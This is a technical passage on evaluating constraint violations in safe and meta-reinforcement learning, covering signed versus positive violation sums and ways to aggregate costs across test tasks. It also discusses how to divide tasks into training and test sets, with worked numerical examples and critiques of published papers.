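Efroni and colleagues could bound the positive sum for only two of their four algorithms. These two plan afresh in each episode by solving a linear programme that contains the constraint. The other two use the *Lagrangian* approach, which penalises cost and adjusts the penalty as learning proceeds, and for these they could bound only the signed sum. The penalty rises after episodes over the limit and falls after episodes under it, so the policy's expected cost can swing back and forth around the limit. If the limit is 10 and an agent's policies alternate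 between expected costs of 20 and 0, the signed sum returns to zero after every second episode, while the positive sum grows by 10 every two episodes. The distinction matters because, as Efroni and colleagues note, many practical algorithms are based on the Lagrangian approach.

They left open whether Lagrangian algorithms could have the stronger guarantee. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a Lagrangian algorithm that does. The sum of its positive excesses grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average positive excess shrinks towards zero. They also do not consider it safe to make up for a violation in one episode with strict compliance in another.

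A bound on the positive sum also limits how many episodes can be seriously unsafe. Each episode that exceeds the limit by at least ε adds at least ε to the sum, so the number of such episodes is at most the sum divided by ε. In the eight-episode trace, the cumulative excess is 38, so at most three episodes can exceed the limit by 10 or more, and two do. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses this argument to show that the share of such episodes approaches zero as learning continues. The signed guarantees of earlier algorithms of this type allow half of all episodes to be unsafe.

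Signed sums are still useful when an algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it ran, as Ni and Kamgarpour's does. The mixture's expected cost is the mean of the policies' expected costs, so the mixture satisfies the constraint if their signed sum is zero or less. If the costs in the trace were expected costs, the mixture would violate the constraint after eight episodes, with an expected cost of 13.5, and satisfy it after twenty, with an expected cost of 9. However, the signed sum is a poor measure of the harm that occurred while the algorithm was collecting the policies.

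Whether it helps to report the signed sum after every episode, and not only at the end, depends on the order of the episodes. Efroni and colleagues' signed bounds hold at every intermediate point, and in the trace the running sum reaches 38 after the fourth episode, so the full curve shows the early violations. But if the twelve episodes with a cost of 6 come first, the running sum drops to −48, and the four unsafe episodes then raise it only to −10, so it never rises above zero. This order is realistic. Efroni and colleagues describe a family of cautious algorithms that build up a budget by running a safe baseline policy and then use it for exploration. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm also begins with only its safe policy, but they require every later policy to be feasible too, which amounts to a positive sum of zero in expected cost.

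Recent papers use both measures, under various names. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls them "cancel" and "hard" violation. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) calls them cumulative and positive cumulative violation. It bounds the positive version when the constraints come from a fixed distribution, but only the signed version when they may change arbitrarily between episodes. Two other terms also mean that safe episodes don't offset violations in other episodes: "strong" violation, used in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), and "cancellation-free" violation, used in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026).

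The formula is a more reliable guide than the name. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) defines constraint violation with a positive part, but takes it after adding up the episodes:

$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]_+.$$

For the twenty-episode record, this gives zero, whereas taking the positive part inside the sum gives 38. The main guarantee in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) also lets safe episodes cancel violations, but an extension removes this cancellation. Among other changes, the extension adjusts the penalty weight on cost only in response to estimated violations, so safe episodes no longer lower the weight.

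These theorems tell an experimenter which sum to report, but not what value to expect after a short adaptation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Efroni and colleagues' bound on the positive sum is

$$H^2\sqrt{S\,\mathcal{N}K},$$

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and 𝒩 a count of possible transitions, which is at least 1. With costs of at most 1 per step, no agent can exceed its limit by more than H per episode, or HK in total. In a grid of 49 cells with 20-step episodes, the bound drops below this trivial maximum only after H²S𝒩 episodes, which is at least 19,600. An agent that has ten episodes to adapt gets no useful assurance from it, and its cumulative excess has to come from measurement.

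### Xu and Zhu's safety at every adaptation step

Xu and Zhu aim to achieve anytime safety with one rule for updating a policy and another for choosing the initial policy.

The update rule has a closed form. With a single constraint, the new policy for task τ is

$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(f_\phi(s,a)+\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big(A_\tau(s,a)-u\,A_{c,\tau}(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

Here f_φ(s, a) is the score that the current policy gives to action a in state s. A_τ is the action's *advantage*, meaning how much more reward it brings on this task than the policy's average action, and A_{c,τ} is the same quantity for cost. The number u is the weight on cost, and η controls how far the new policy may move from the current one. The update thus makes actions that bring reward more likely and actions that bring cost less likely. Xu and Zhu prove that if the current policy is safe on the task and the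 step is suitably small, a solution exists, and the new policy is also safe and earns at least as much reward. The next step can then start from the new policy with the same guarantee.

This chain of reasoning needs a safe first policy. In meta-training, Xu and Zhu therefore maximise the reward that policies achieve after adaptation, under the condition that the starting policy's expected cost on every task is at most d + δ. The allowance δ is

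$$\delta=\frac{4\gamma\alpha A_c^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R-\epsilon,$$

where γ is the discount factor, R depends on the task distribution, A_c^max is a bound on the cost advantage and α is a further constant of the analysis. The designer chooses ε between zero and the value of the whole first term.

The choice of ε trades safety against reward. With the largest ε, the allowance is zero and the adapted policy stays within the limit on every task, but the theorem compares its reward with a less demanding standard, the best policy that keeps a margin of ε below the limit. If ε is zero, the theorem compares the reward with the true optimum, but the adapted policy may exceed the limit by up to δ. Xu and Zhu describe all the adapted policies as safe, though the theorem supports this in the strict sense only if the allowance is zero.

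A positive allowance also applies to the starting policy, which may run for many episodes. With a limit of 10 and an allowance of 3, the starting policy may have an expected cost of 13 on a new task. If the agent collects 20 episodes before its first update, those episodes alone can add 60 to the cumulative excess in expected cost. The theoretical allowance can also be very large. At γ = 0.99, the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 39,600, so the product of α, A_c^max and R would have to be below about 0.00025 to keep the largest allowance under 10.

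Ni and Kamgarpour object that the guarantee assumes a known test task. Both advantages in the update formula refer to the new task, and someone who knows its dynamics, reward and cost can calculate them. A robot in an unfamiliar room has to estimate them from the episodes it has run. If it underestimates the cost of an action, the update may raise that action's probability too much. The proof that a safe policy leads to another safe policy does not cover this error.

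*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres et al., 2025) addresses estimation directly, though in ordinary reinforcement learning. It shows that each update turns a safe policy into another safe policy with more than a prescribed probability if the agent collects enough episodes, and it calculates a sufficient number. These probabilities multiply across updates, so if each of 15 updates preserves safety with 95% probability, the guarantee for all 15 is only 46%.

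Xu and Zhu's experiments use three simulated running robots (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper) and three collision-avoidance environments (Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle). For Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle, they plot the cost at meta-test from 0 to 15 adaptation steps, with a dashed line marking the limit. Each point shows the largest accumulated cost on any test task. This display is better than most because it includes the starting policy, at step 0, and doesn't let safe tasks compensate for an unsafe one. A bound on violation averaged over tasks, like the one in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), does not rule out such compensation in the same way. Xu and Zhu report strict compliance with the constraints.

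The curve is still not enough to calculate cumulative excess, because one adaptation step can take many episodes. Suppose three successive policies cost 28, 16 and 8 per episode, with a limit of 10. Adding the amounts above the limit at the three points gives 24. But if the agent ran the first two policies for 20 episodes each to collect data, the cumulative excess was 480. Methods of this kind probably need many episodes. Li and colleagues left Xu and Zhu's method and two similar ones out of their comparison because they could not get these methods to perform satisfactorily within their interaction budget. Xu and Zhu report up to 50% faster testing, but this refers to computation time, not the number of episodes.

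The worst task may also change from step to step. With a limit of 10, if one task costs 14 and then 8, and another costs 8 and then 14, the curve of the largest cost stays at 14. Summing the excess along that curve gives 8, although each task exceeded the limit by only 4 in total. The curve correctly shows that some task was over the limit at each step, but a total for the adaptation period requires the record of each task.

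Yuan, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, study physical robots that face a sequence of tasks and update their meta-parameters between them. Their method masks the learned policy to make the probability of unsafe actions sufficiently small. To choose the meta-parameters for the next task, they treat the sequence of tasks as a reinforcement learning problem in which the current task is the state and the next meta-parameters are the action. They evaluate the method on the Frozen Lake grid world and three simulated robots (Acrobot, Half-Cheetah and Hopper).

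Because such a robot meta-trains in the real world, the record has to cover the whole sequence of tasks. Over that many steps, the exact value of a "sufficiently small" probability matters a great deal. If the mask leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unsafe action at each step, the chance of at least one unsafe action in eight episodes of 1,000 steps is about 8%. If the chance per step is 1 in 1,000, at least one unsafe action is almost certain over the same eight episodes.

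### Plots that hide the adaptation period

In meta-reinforcement learning, a plot's horizontal axis can show progress through meta-training or through adaptation to a new task. The invented costs below are for three versions of an agent, saved at different stages of meta-training and tested on the same new task with a cost limit of 10.

| Meta-training iterations | Starting policy | After 1 adaptation step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
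|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 58 | 57 | 55 |
| 150 | 40 | 26 | 15 | 11 |
| 300 | 28 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

A curve over meta-training iterations plots one column of the table. If that column is the policy after three adaptation steps, the cost falls from 55 to 11 to 5 and ends safely below the limit. A curve over adaptation steps plots one row. In the bottom row, for the fully trained agent, the cost starts at 28, and two of the four policies exceed the limit. The first curve would not show these violations even if it included more iterations, because it uses only one number from each row.

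Xu and Zhu publish both kinds of curve. Their meta-training curves show the cost of the policy after one adaptation step, which corresponds to the third column of the table, and their meta-test curves correspond to the bottom row. For Half-Cheetah, the cost axis is labeled from 20 to 80 in the meta-training plot and from 9.5 to 12.5 in the meta-test plot. A reader who mistook the steep fall in the meta-training curve for adaptation would badly misjudge how the cost changes on a new task.

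Li and colleagues also plot violations over meta-training. In their speed-tracking experiment, they train on 100 tasks, test on 30, and plot the number of unsafe steps per episode averaged over the test tasks, with separate curves for five of them. They do not specify whether these steps occur in the adaptation stage or in the later stage, after the agent has redrawn its hidden task variable. Either way, their method's near-zero violations are good evidence that the agent is safe, but they would support a claim about safe adaptation only if they were measured during the adaptation stage.

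Averaging several episodes into each point can hide violations, even in a plot with adaptation episodes on its horizontal axis. Averaging the eight-episode trace in blocks of four gives two points, 19.5 and 7.5, and lowers the apparent peak excess from 18 to 9.5. A short spike can disappear completely, as it can in the epoch averages of *CSPO*. A moving average has the same effect, and it also looks like a curve of single episodes.

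Averaging over repeated runs can also hide spikes, even when every episode has its own point. If ten runs of ten episodes each contain one episode with a cost of 30, in a different position in each run, and all other episodes have a cost of 6, the average curve is flat at 8.4. That is below the limit of 10, although every run exceeded the limit by 20 in one episode. Plotting the separate runs as thin lines behind the average would make the spikes visible. For a single figure, the experimenter should find the peak excess of each run first and then average the peaks, which gives 20 here, whereas the peak excess of the average curve is zero.

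## Combine the results of different test tasks

An experiment with ten test tasks produces ten cost records, but a results table usually has room for only one or two numbers per method. The experimenter first summarises each task's record in a single number, such as the cost of the last episode or the cumulative excess, and then combines these numbers across tasks. Combining them can make an unsafe method appear safe, because tasks in which the agent is safe may offset tasks in which it is not.

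Suppose a robot adapts to ten rooms with a cost limit of 10 per episode. In nine of them, its costs over eight episodes are 28, 22, 16, 12, 9, 8, 7 and 6, as in the previous section. In the tenth, its cost stays at 35 in every episode.

### Seven measures

Let N be the number of test tasks, X_i the cost of task i and d_i its limit. For now, X_i is the cost of the last episode, so nine tasks have a cost of 6 and one has a cost of 35.

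The *mean cost* is the average of the X_i. It estimates the expected cost of a randomly drawn task, so it is the right figure for a company that wants to predict its total bill for damage done by a thousand robots. In the example it is 8.9, which is below the limit.

The *mean signed excess* subtracts each task's limit first, and the *mean positive excess* also replaces negative results by zero:

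$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(X_i-d_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}[X_i-d_i]_+ .$$

The mean signed excess is −1.1, because the nine good tasks contribute −4 each, or −36 in total, and the tenth contributes 25. If all tasks have the same limit, this measure equals the mean cost minus that limit, so it adds no information beyond the mean cost. The mean positive excess is 2.5, because it counts the good tasks as zero. It would also be 2.5 if every task exceeded its limit by 2.5.

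The *share of tasks over the limit* distinguishes those two cases (10% and 100%), but it does not measure how far a task exceeds the limit. A task with a cost of 10.1 counts as much as one with a cost of 35.

A *quantile* is the smallest cost that at least a chosen share of tasks does not exceed. The 90% quantile in the example is 6, and it would still be 6 if the tenth task had a cost of 3,500. The 95% quantile is 35. Quantiles can jump like this in small test sets. Many software packages smooth the jump by interpolating between neighbouring tasks, which here gives a 90% quantile of 8.9. Experimenters who report a quantile from a few tasks should therefore also report how they computed it.

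The *tail mean* is the average over the worst given fraction of tasks. Much of the literature calls it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If X₍₁₎ is the largest cost, X₍₂₎ the second largest and so on, and if the fraction α makes k = αN a whole number, then

$$\text{tail mean}_{\alpha}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}X_{(j)} .$$

For the worst fifth of ten tasks, k is 2 and the tail mean is (35 + 6)/2 = 20.5. Unlike the 90% quantile, the tail mean rises with the cost of the worst task. If αN is not a whole number, the last task gets a partial weight, so the tail mean for the worst quarter of ten tasks is (35 + 6 + 0.5 × 6)/2.5 = 17.6. The tail mean equals the ordinary mean when α = 1 and the maximum when α = 1/N. It is also an upper bound on the average cost under some kinds of distribution shift.

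The *maximum* is the cost of the worst test task. In the example, it is 35, or an excess of 25. Tasks outside the test set may have a higher cost.

| Measure | Question it answers | Ten-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | What does a task cost on average? | 8.9 |
| Mean signed excess | Is the total cost of all tasks within the total of their limits? | −1.1 |
| Mean positive excess | How large are the breaches, averaged over all tasks? | 2.5 |
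| Share over the limit | How often does a task breach its limit? | 10% |
| 90% quantile | What cost do nine out of ten tasks stay within? | 6 |
| Tail mean, worst fifth | What do the worst tasks cost on average? | 20.5 |
| Maximum | What does the worst test task cost? | 35 |

An experimenter who reports only the mean cost, the mean signed excess or the 90% quantile would conclude that the robot respects the limit, but the other four measures show that it exceeds it in one room.

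The same measures work for the whole adaptation period if X_i is the cumulative excess of task i and the limits are left out, since they have already been subtracted. The nine good tasks then each have a value of 38, and the tenth has 8 × 25 = 200. The mean is 54.2, the tail mean of the worst fifth is 119 and the maximum is 200.

Averaging the cost curves of the ten tasks before calculating the metrics gives misleading results. The robot needs four episodes to become safe in nine of the rooms and never becomes safe in the tenth. The averaged curve is 28.7, 23.3, 17.9, 14.3, 11.6, 10.7, 9.8 and 8.9. It first drops below the limit in the seventh episode, so an experimenter who relied on it would conclude that the robot needs six episodes to become safe. The cumulative excess of the averaged curve is 46.5, less than the correct mean of 54.2, because costs below the limit in the good tasks' later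 episodes offset part of the tenth task's excess.

Averaging over training runs can hide a bad task, just as it hid spikes in the previous section. If ten agents, trained with different random seeds, each have a final cost of 35 in a different one of the ten rooms, the average over agents is 8.9 in every room, and even the maximum over rooms is below the limit. As with peaks, the experimenter should calculate the maximum or tail mean for each agent and then average over agents.

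### Tasks with different limits

A task's definition includes its cost limit, so limits may differ within one test set. For example, more contact might be acceptable in a warehouse than in a nursery. Suppose two tasks have limits of 5 and 15, and the agent's cost is 9 in both. Plotting the mean cost of 9 against the mean limit of 10 makes the agent look safe, but it exceeds the first task's limit by 4, or 80%.

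Subtracting each task's limit before averaging can still hide a violation. The second task is 6 units under its limit, which cancels the first task's 4 units of excess and gives a mean signed excess of −1. Counting tasks under the limit as zero gives a mean positive excess of 2, and the share of tasks over the limit is 50%.

Dividing each cost by its limit is another common way to make tasks comparable, and it is necessary if the costs have different units, such as contacts in one task and joules in another. In the example, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.6, and their mean of 1.2 reveals a violation. But if the costs were 2 and 20, the ratios would be 0.4 and 1.33, and their mean of 0.87 would hide that the second task is 5 over its limit. The experimenter still needs to take the positive part for each task, by setting any ratio below 1 to 1 before averaging. Ratios also can't be used when the limit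 is zero, so the plain excess is the only choice for tasks that allow no cost.

For plots, the simplest solution is to draw each task's signed excess as its own curve, with one line at zero. A task breaches its limit wherever its curve is above that line, whatever the limit is.

### A guarantee averaged over tasks

*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, ICLR 2023) gave the first proven guarantees for both reward and constraint violation in safe meta-reinforcement learning. It already averaged over tasks, measuring safety by the mean signed excess over the constraint limit.

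In their setting, T tasks arrive one after another. On task t, the agent begins with a starting policy, makes M updates with an existing safe reinforcement learning algorithm called CRPO, and obtains a returned policy π̂_t. The meta-learner then chooses a starting policy and a step size for the next task. It moves the starting policy towards the policies returned so far, with more weight on the states that those policies visit often. For a single constraint, the *task-averaged constraint violation* is

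$$\bar{R}_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[J_{c,t}(\hat{\pi}_t)\big]-d_t\Big),$$

where J_{c,t} is the expected discounted cost on task t and the outer expectation covers the randomness of the algorithm. Nothing in the formula stops a task with cost to spare from cancelling a breach in another. For the two tasks above, with limits of 5 and 15, it gives −1.

The formula also covers only the returned policies, so it matters how CRPO selects them. In *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020), the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost before each update. If the estimate is at most the limit plus a tolerance η, the algorithm adds the policy to a list and uses the next update to improve reward. If the estimate is higher, it leaves the policy off the list and uses the next update to reduce cost. At the end, it draws the returned policy uniformly at random from the list. The appendix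 by Khattar and colleagues uses the same rule.

CRPO thus excludes the clearly unsafe policies from the result, but it must first run them on the task to estimate their costs. Suppose the eight costs in the trace (28, 22, 16, 12, 9, 8, 7 and 6) are the expected costs of eight successive policies and the tolerance is 1. The list then holds the last four policies, whose average cost is 7.5. The task counts as −2.5 in the task-averaged violation, although half of the policies exceeded the limit, by a total of 38.

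In the tenth room of the example, where every policy has a cost of 35, the list would be empty, leaving no policy to return. The theory avoids this by setting each task's tolerance high enough that at least one policy qualifies, which here requires 25. If the other nine tasks keep a tolerance of 1, the task-averaged violation is (9 × (−2.5) + 25)/10 = 0.25, which looks like a very slight breach even though the mean positive excess of the returned policies is 2.5 and the total excess of all the policies the agent tried is 542.

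A tolerance also allows policies on the list to exceed the limit. Khattar and colleagues point out that such policies can earn more reward than the best policy within the limit, which invalidates a step in the original proof for CRPO. They repair the proof by adding an assumption that restricts how much more these policies earn.

The proof of the task-averaged guarantee is stronger than the definition requires. It starts from a bound for each separate task. In a simplified version, which assumes that the algorithm knows the value of every action exactly, the bound is

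$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{c,t}(\hat{\pi}_t)\big]-d_t\ \le\ \frac{2D_t}{\alpha_t M}+\frac{4\alpha_t c_{\max}^2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

Here α_t is the step size, c_max is the largest possible reward or cost per step, and |𝒮| and |𝒜| are the numbers of states and actions. D_t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the task's optimal policy and the starting policy, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. The right-hand side is never negative, so it bounds the task's positive excess as well as its signed excess. The average of the right-hand sides over tasks therefore also bounds the mean positive excess, so Khattar and colleagues could have stated their theorem for this stricter measure, in which safe tasks can't cancel unsafe ones.

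Even so, an average can hide a large violation in a single task. The bound for a task grows with D_t, and the theorem depends on *task similarity*, the average of D_t for the best single starting policy, which is smaller when tasks are more similar. If 99 tasks share the same optimal policy and the hundredth has a divergence of 5 from it, the average is at most 0.05, which makes the tasks look nearly identical. But if the agent starts from the shared policy, the divergence in the hundredth task is still 5, 100 times the average. The theorem guarantees that average violation falls as the meta-learner sees more tasks and the agent makes more updates per task, but it doesn't rule out one unusual task staying far above its limit for a long time.

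The bound is also too loose to be useful for a short adaptation period. For example, on a grid of 16 cells with four actions, costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.9 and a divergence of 1, the right-hand side is about 500 after 8 updates, even with the best step size, while no policy can have a discounted cost above 10. The experimenter therefore has to measure the violation, as with the regret bounds in the previous section.

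Khattar and colleagues combine the results of different test tasks in four simulated environments. All the methods they compare use CRPO on the test task but start from different policies: the meta-learned one, a policy from another task (called "pre-trained"), one of two kinds of average of earlier policies, or a random one. Each environment has a setting with high task similarity and one with low similarity.

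- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 by 4 grid of ice and incurs cost when it falls into a hole, with a limit of 0.3. There are 10 tasks. For high similarity, nine grids differ from the first by a single cell. For low similarity, each cell is frozen with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7.
- In Acrobot, a robot with two links has to swing its end up to a certain height, and each link incurs cost if it swings in a forbidden direction. The 50 tasks differ in the links' masses and centres of gravity, and also in the cost limits. The noise that creates these differences has a variance of 0.1 or 0.3.
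- In Half-Cheetah, the robot has to run at a target speed while keeping its head near a set height. There are 100 tasks, with targets between 0.35 and 0.65 metres per second for high similarity and between 0 and 1 for low similarity.
- In Humanoid, a two-legged robot has to walk in a given direction while holding its arms near set angles. There are 250 tasks with different directions.

With low task similarity, the meta-learned starting policy reached high reward and low violation faster than the alternatives in Frozen Lake, and it reached zero violation in Acrobot. The pre-trained policy earned high reward in Acrobot but did not satisfy both constraints, and in Half-Cheetah it did not satisfy the constraint within 10 steps. With high task similarity, the pre-trained policy was competitive in Frozen Lake and Acrobot, as expected when the test task is almost the same as the pre-training task.

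These results support the claim that a good starting policy shortens the unsafe phase, but they are less informative about differences between test tasks. The appendix describes 10 runs of each method "on the test task", which suggests a single task per environment. In that case, the spread between runs reflects chance in learning rather than differences between tasks. However, the captions describe the dashed line in each plot as the "averaged thresholds", which suggests more than one task. Averaging the limits doesn't matter in Frozen Lake, where the limit is always 0.3. But if the Acrobot runs used tasks with different limits, a curve could stay below the dashed line even if some runs breached their own limits, as in the example with limits of 5 and 15.

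The plotted points can also be averages over episodes. In Frozen Lake, each of the 8 steps on the test task consists of 5 episodes, and the plots show the average cost per step, so a single bad episode among the first five would be hard to detect.

For Humanoid, the appendix gives the same range of walking directions, from −π/4 to π/4, for both similarity settings. One of the two is presumably a misprint, since the environment allows directions from −π/2 to π/2 and the text describes the second setting as more varied. With the ranges as printed, the Humanoid results can't show how similarity affects safety.

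If all tasks have nearly the same cost, the mean, the tail mean and the maximum are nearly equal, so the choice of measure hardly matters. It matters most when tasks differ, which Khattar and colleagues consider likely in the real world. Tasks with similar descriptions can also have different costs. For example, changing one cell of a frozen lake grid can put a hole in the only safe route, and an average over ten such grids would give the changed grid a weight of one tenth.

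Later papers still used the method as a baseline, for example *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*. Some theoretical work has moved away from averages. Ni and Kamgarpour sort earlier work by whether the meta-learned policy satisfies the constraints in expectation over tasks, as in the 2023 framework, or uniformly across tasks. Their own guarantee holds with high probability for each test task drawn from the distribution.

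### A speed limit that matters in half the tasks

In their experiments, Li and colleagues measure the number of unsafe steps per episode. This number is never negative, so a safe task can't cancel out the violations in an unsafe one, but it can still dilute them by lowering the average.

The ISDAC method has one policy for the task and another for safety. A neural network called the safety critic estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe if it takes a given action, based on the robot's state and what the agent has inferred about the task. Before each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action is below 1 − δ, where δ is a small number, the agent takes the safety policy's action instead. This check continues during meta-test.

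Li and colleagues compare ISDAC with PEARL, which has no safety mechanism, and with PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for expected cost. They use two versions of the Half-Cheetah robot, with three random seeds each. The first version has two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, with a speed limit of 6. Reward increases with speed, so it conflicts with safety in both tasks. The plots show each task separately as well as the average, so averaging across the two tasks hides little.

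The second version is the speed-tracking experiment described earlier, with 100 training and 30 test tasks, target speeds between 0 and 3, and a speed limit of 1.5. If the target is 1, even an agent that ignores safety will take few unsafe steps once it tracks the target well, because following the reward keeps it below the limit. If the target is 2.5, the same agent will spend most of the episode above the limit. About half of the average therefore comes from test tasks that are nearly useless for telling a safe method from an unsafe one.

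A method that averages 20 unsafe steps per episode over 30 tasks could have none in the 15 easy tasks and 40 in each of the 15 hard ones. The average also depends on how many hard tasks are in the test set. If easy and hard tasks are equally likely to be drawn, about 19 out of 20 random sets of 30 tasks contain between 10 and 20 hard ones. An agent with 60 unsafe steps per episode in every hard task and none in the others would average 20 on a set with 10 hard tasks and 40 on a set with 20, although its behaviour is the same.

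Li and colleagues usefully supplement the average with separate curves for five of the tasks. These show that ISDAC performs about as well as PEARL on slow targets and trades reward for safety on fast ones. PEARL achieves high returns but violates the constraint severely, and PEARL-Lagrangian reduces the violations but does not bring them close to zero.

ISDAC's low average is quite strong evidence that no task has many violations, because violation counts can't be negative, so the average limits how high any one of them can be. If 30 tasks average 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, no single task can average more than 15. PEARL-Lagrangian's average is well above zero, so the reader needs the separate curves to see where the violations occur.

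The experimenter could also plot one point per test task, with target speed on the horizontal axis and unsafe steps on the vertical axis. All 30 tasks would fit in one plot, and a rise in violations just above 1.5 would be easy to see. If there is room only for numbers, separate averages for targets up to 1.5 and above 1.5 would be better than a single average. This split follows from the definition of the tasks, so the experimenter can fix it before seeing any results. Grouping tasks afterwards by how well the method did would make any method look good on its best group.

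However the results are combined, they cannot show whether the agent can discover an unknown hazard without first running into it, as a robot in an unfamiliar room must. The speed limit is the same in every task, so the agent has to learn only what the reward is, not what is unsafe. Low violations in all 30 tasks would show that the agent keeps to the limit even when breaking it would earn more reward.

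A method can also average over tasks during training. ISDAC uses one penalty weight for all training tasks and adjusts it according to the sum over tasks of the safety estimate minus 1 − δ. Suppose δ is 0.01 and there are 100 tasks. If the estimate is 1 in 99 of them and 0 in the last, the average is exactly 0.99, and the weight stops changing even though the agent is certain to violate the constraint in one task. ISDAC also has a check before each step that applies to every task separately. A method that relies only on a shared penalty lacks this protection, so experimenters testing one should look at the individual tasks with particular care.

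### Averages or worst cases

The best argument for averages is that they are stable and easy to compare. Every task contributes, so one odd task has a limited effect, and the expected value of the mean is the same for 10 test tasks as for 100. The maximum, however, tends to grow with the size of the test set. If an agent fails badly in 2% of all tasks, a set of 10 test tasks has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, while a set of 100 has an 87% chance. A paper that tests on more tasks will therefore tend to report a worse maximum for the same agent, and the maximum from a small test set is a very noisy estimate.

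The mean is also the right measure if one party bears the cost of all the tasks. A company that runs robots in ten of its own warehouses can offset damage in one with savings in the other nine. This reasoning does not apply when the ten tasks are the homes of ten families. The family in the tenth home gets no benefit from the robot's good behaviour elsewhere, so a mean cost of 8.9 does not justify the harm to that family. A limit on the maximum cost ensures that the method does not sacrifice any tested task for the others.

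Xu and Zhu also account for the worst task during training. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, each update of the shared safe policy uses the task in which the current policy violates its constraint most.

The maximum can also mislead. The example agent has costs of 6 in nine rooms and 35 in the tenth. An agent with costs of 30 in nine rooms and 34 in the tenth has a slightly lower maximum, although it exceeds the limit in every room. The share of tasks over the limit is 10% for the first agent and 100% for the second, and the tail mean over the worst fifth of tasks is 20.5 for the first and 32 for the second. The maximum is therefore best used to set a requirement, such as that no task may exceed its limit, and another measure can rank the methods that fail it.

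A high maximum can also result from the task rather than the method. If the tenth room places the robot in contact with an obstacle that it cannot leave for 35 steps, every method will have a cost of at least 35 there, and the maximum will be a poor measure of any of them. The theory of Ni and Kamgarpour rules this out by assuming that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin in every task, but a randomly generated test set may not meet that assumption. The experimenter can check by training a separate agent on each suspicious task, with no limit on interaction or on violations during training, and recording the lowest cost it reaches. If that cost is above the limit, the task should appear separately in the results, with the lowest cost found. If it is below the limit, the violation is a real failure of the method, and the task has to stay in the maximum.

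The tail mean is a reasonable compromise for a main result when different people bear the costs. It gives the worst tasks more weight than the mean does and depends less on a single task than the maximum does. The fraction α should be large enough to include several tasks. With 30 test tasks, the worst fifth contains six, but with ten it contains only two, and in the example one of these is an ordinary task with a cost of 6. The experimenter should also fix α in advance, because the choice can determine whether the result is above or below the limit of 10. In the example, the tail mean is 35 for the worst tenth, 20.5 for the worst fifth and 11.8 for the worst half, and it drops below the limit once α exceeds about 0.7.

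## Divide the tasks into training and test sets

The measures in the previous section describe only the tasks in the test set. How well they generalize to other tasks depends on how the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

### Five kinds of split

The least demanding test reuses the training tasks. Li and colleagues do this in their two-task Half-Cheetah experiment, which has no held-out task. This test shows whether the agent can identify which training task it is in without violating the constraint. An agent that has memorised a safe policy for each task can pass.

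An experimenter can instead draw new test tasks from the training distribution, as Ni and Kamgarpour assume in their guarantee. These tasks can be very close to the training tasks. In the speed-tracking experiment of Li and colleagues, with 100 training targets between 0 and 3, a new target is on average only about 0.015 from the nearest training target. New tasks can differ more from the training tasks when they have many parameters. For example, 25 obstacles can be placed on a 9 by 9 grid in more than 10²⁰ ways, so a new draw practically never repeats a training grid, although the agent can still learn what such grids usually look like.

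Another option is to leave gaps inside the training range and test in those gaps. Moeini and colleagues vary the target speed of two running robots between 0.5 and 1.0 times a reference speed, in steps of 0.05, and keep some of these values out of training. An agent trained at 0.70 and 0.80 may manage 0.75 by interpolating between what it learned at those speeds. Interpolation is not always safe, however. If the agent learned to pass an obstacle on the left in one task and on the right in another, a policy halfway between them hits the obstacle.

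A test beyond the training range requires extrapolation. Moeini and colleagues aim for this in their grid world by placing goals and obstacles mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing. A cell at distance r from the centre receives an obstacle with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-\alpha r}\ \text{in training}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{\alpha r}\ \text{in testing}.$$

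The two distributions provably stop overlapping as α grows without bound, but the experiments use an α of 0.5. At that value, a single obstacle on a 9 by 9 grid has about a 72% chance of being in the 37 cells nearest the centre in training, and about a 23% chance in testing. The test tasks would therefore be very unusual in training but still possible, because any cell can hold an obstacle in either phase.

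The most demanding test uses new kinds of task, for which adjusting a familiar skill to a new speed or position is not enough. For example, a robot arm might train on pushing, reaching and opening drawers, and then have to learn a kind of manipulation it has never tried.

This order ranks test tasks by how new they are, and newer tasks are not always harder. Moeini and colleagues compared their method with a transformer that imitates the learning histories of a safe algorithm. The transformer did fairly well in the grid world with obstacles near the edge. With the four-legged Ant robot, whose test speeds lay inside the training range, the transformer's cost rose and its return fell from episode to episode.

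### Which part of the task changes

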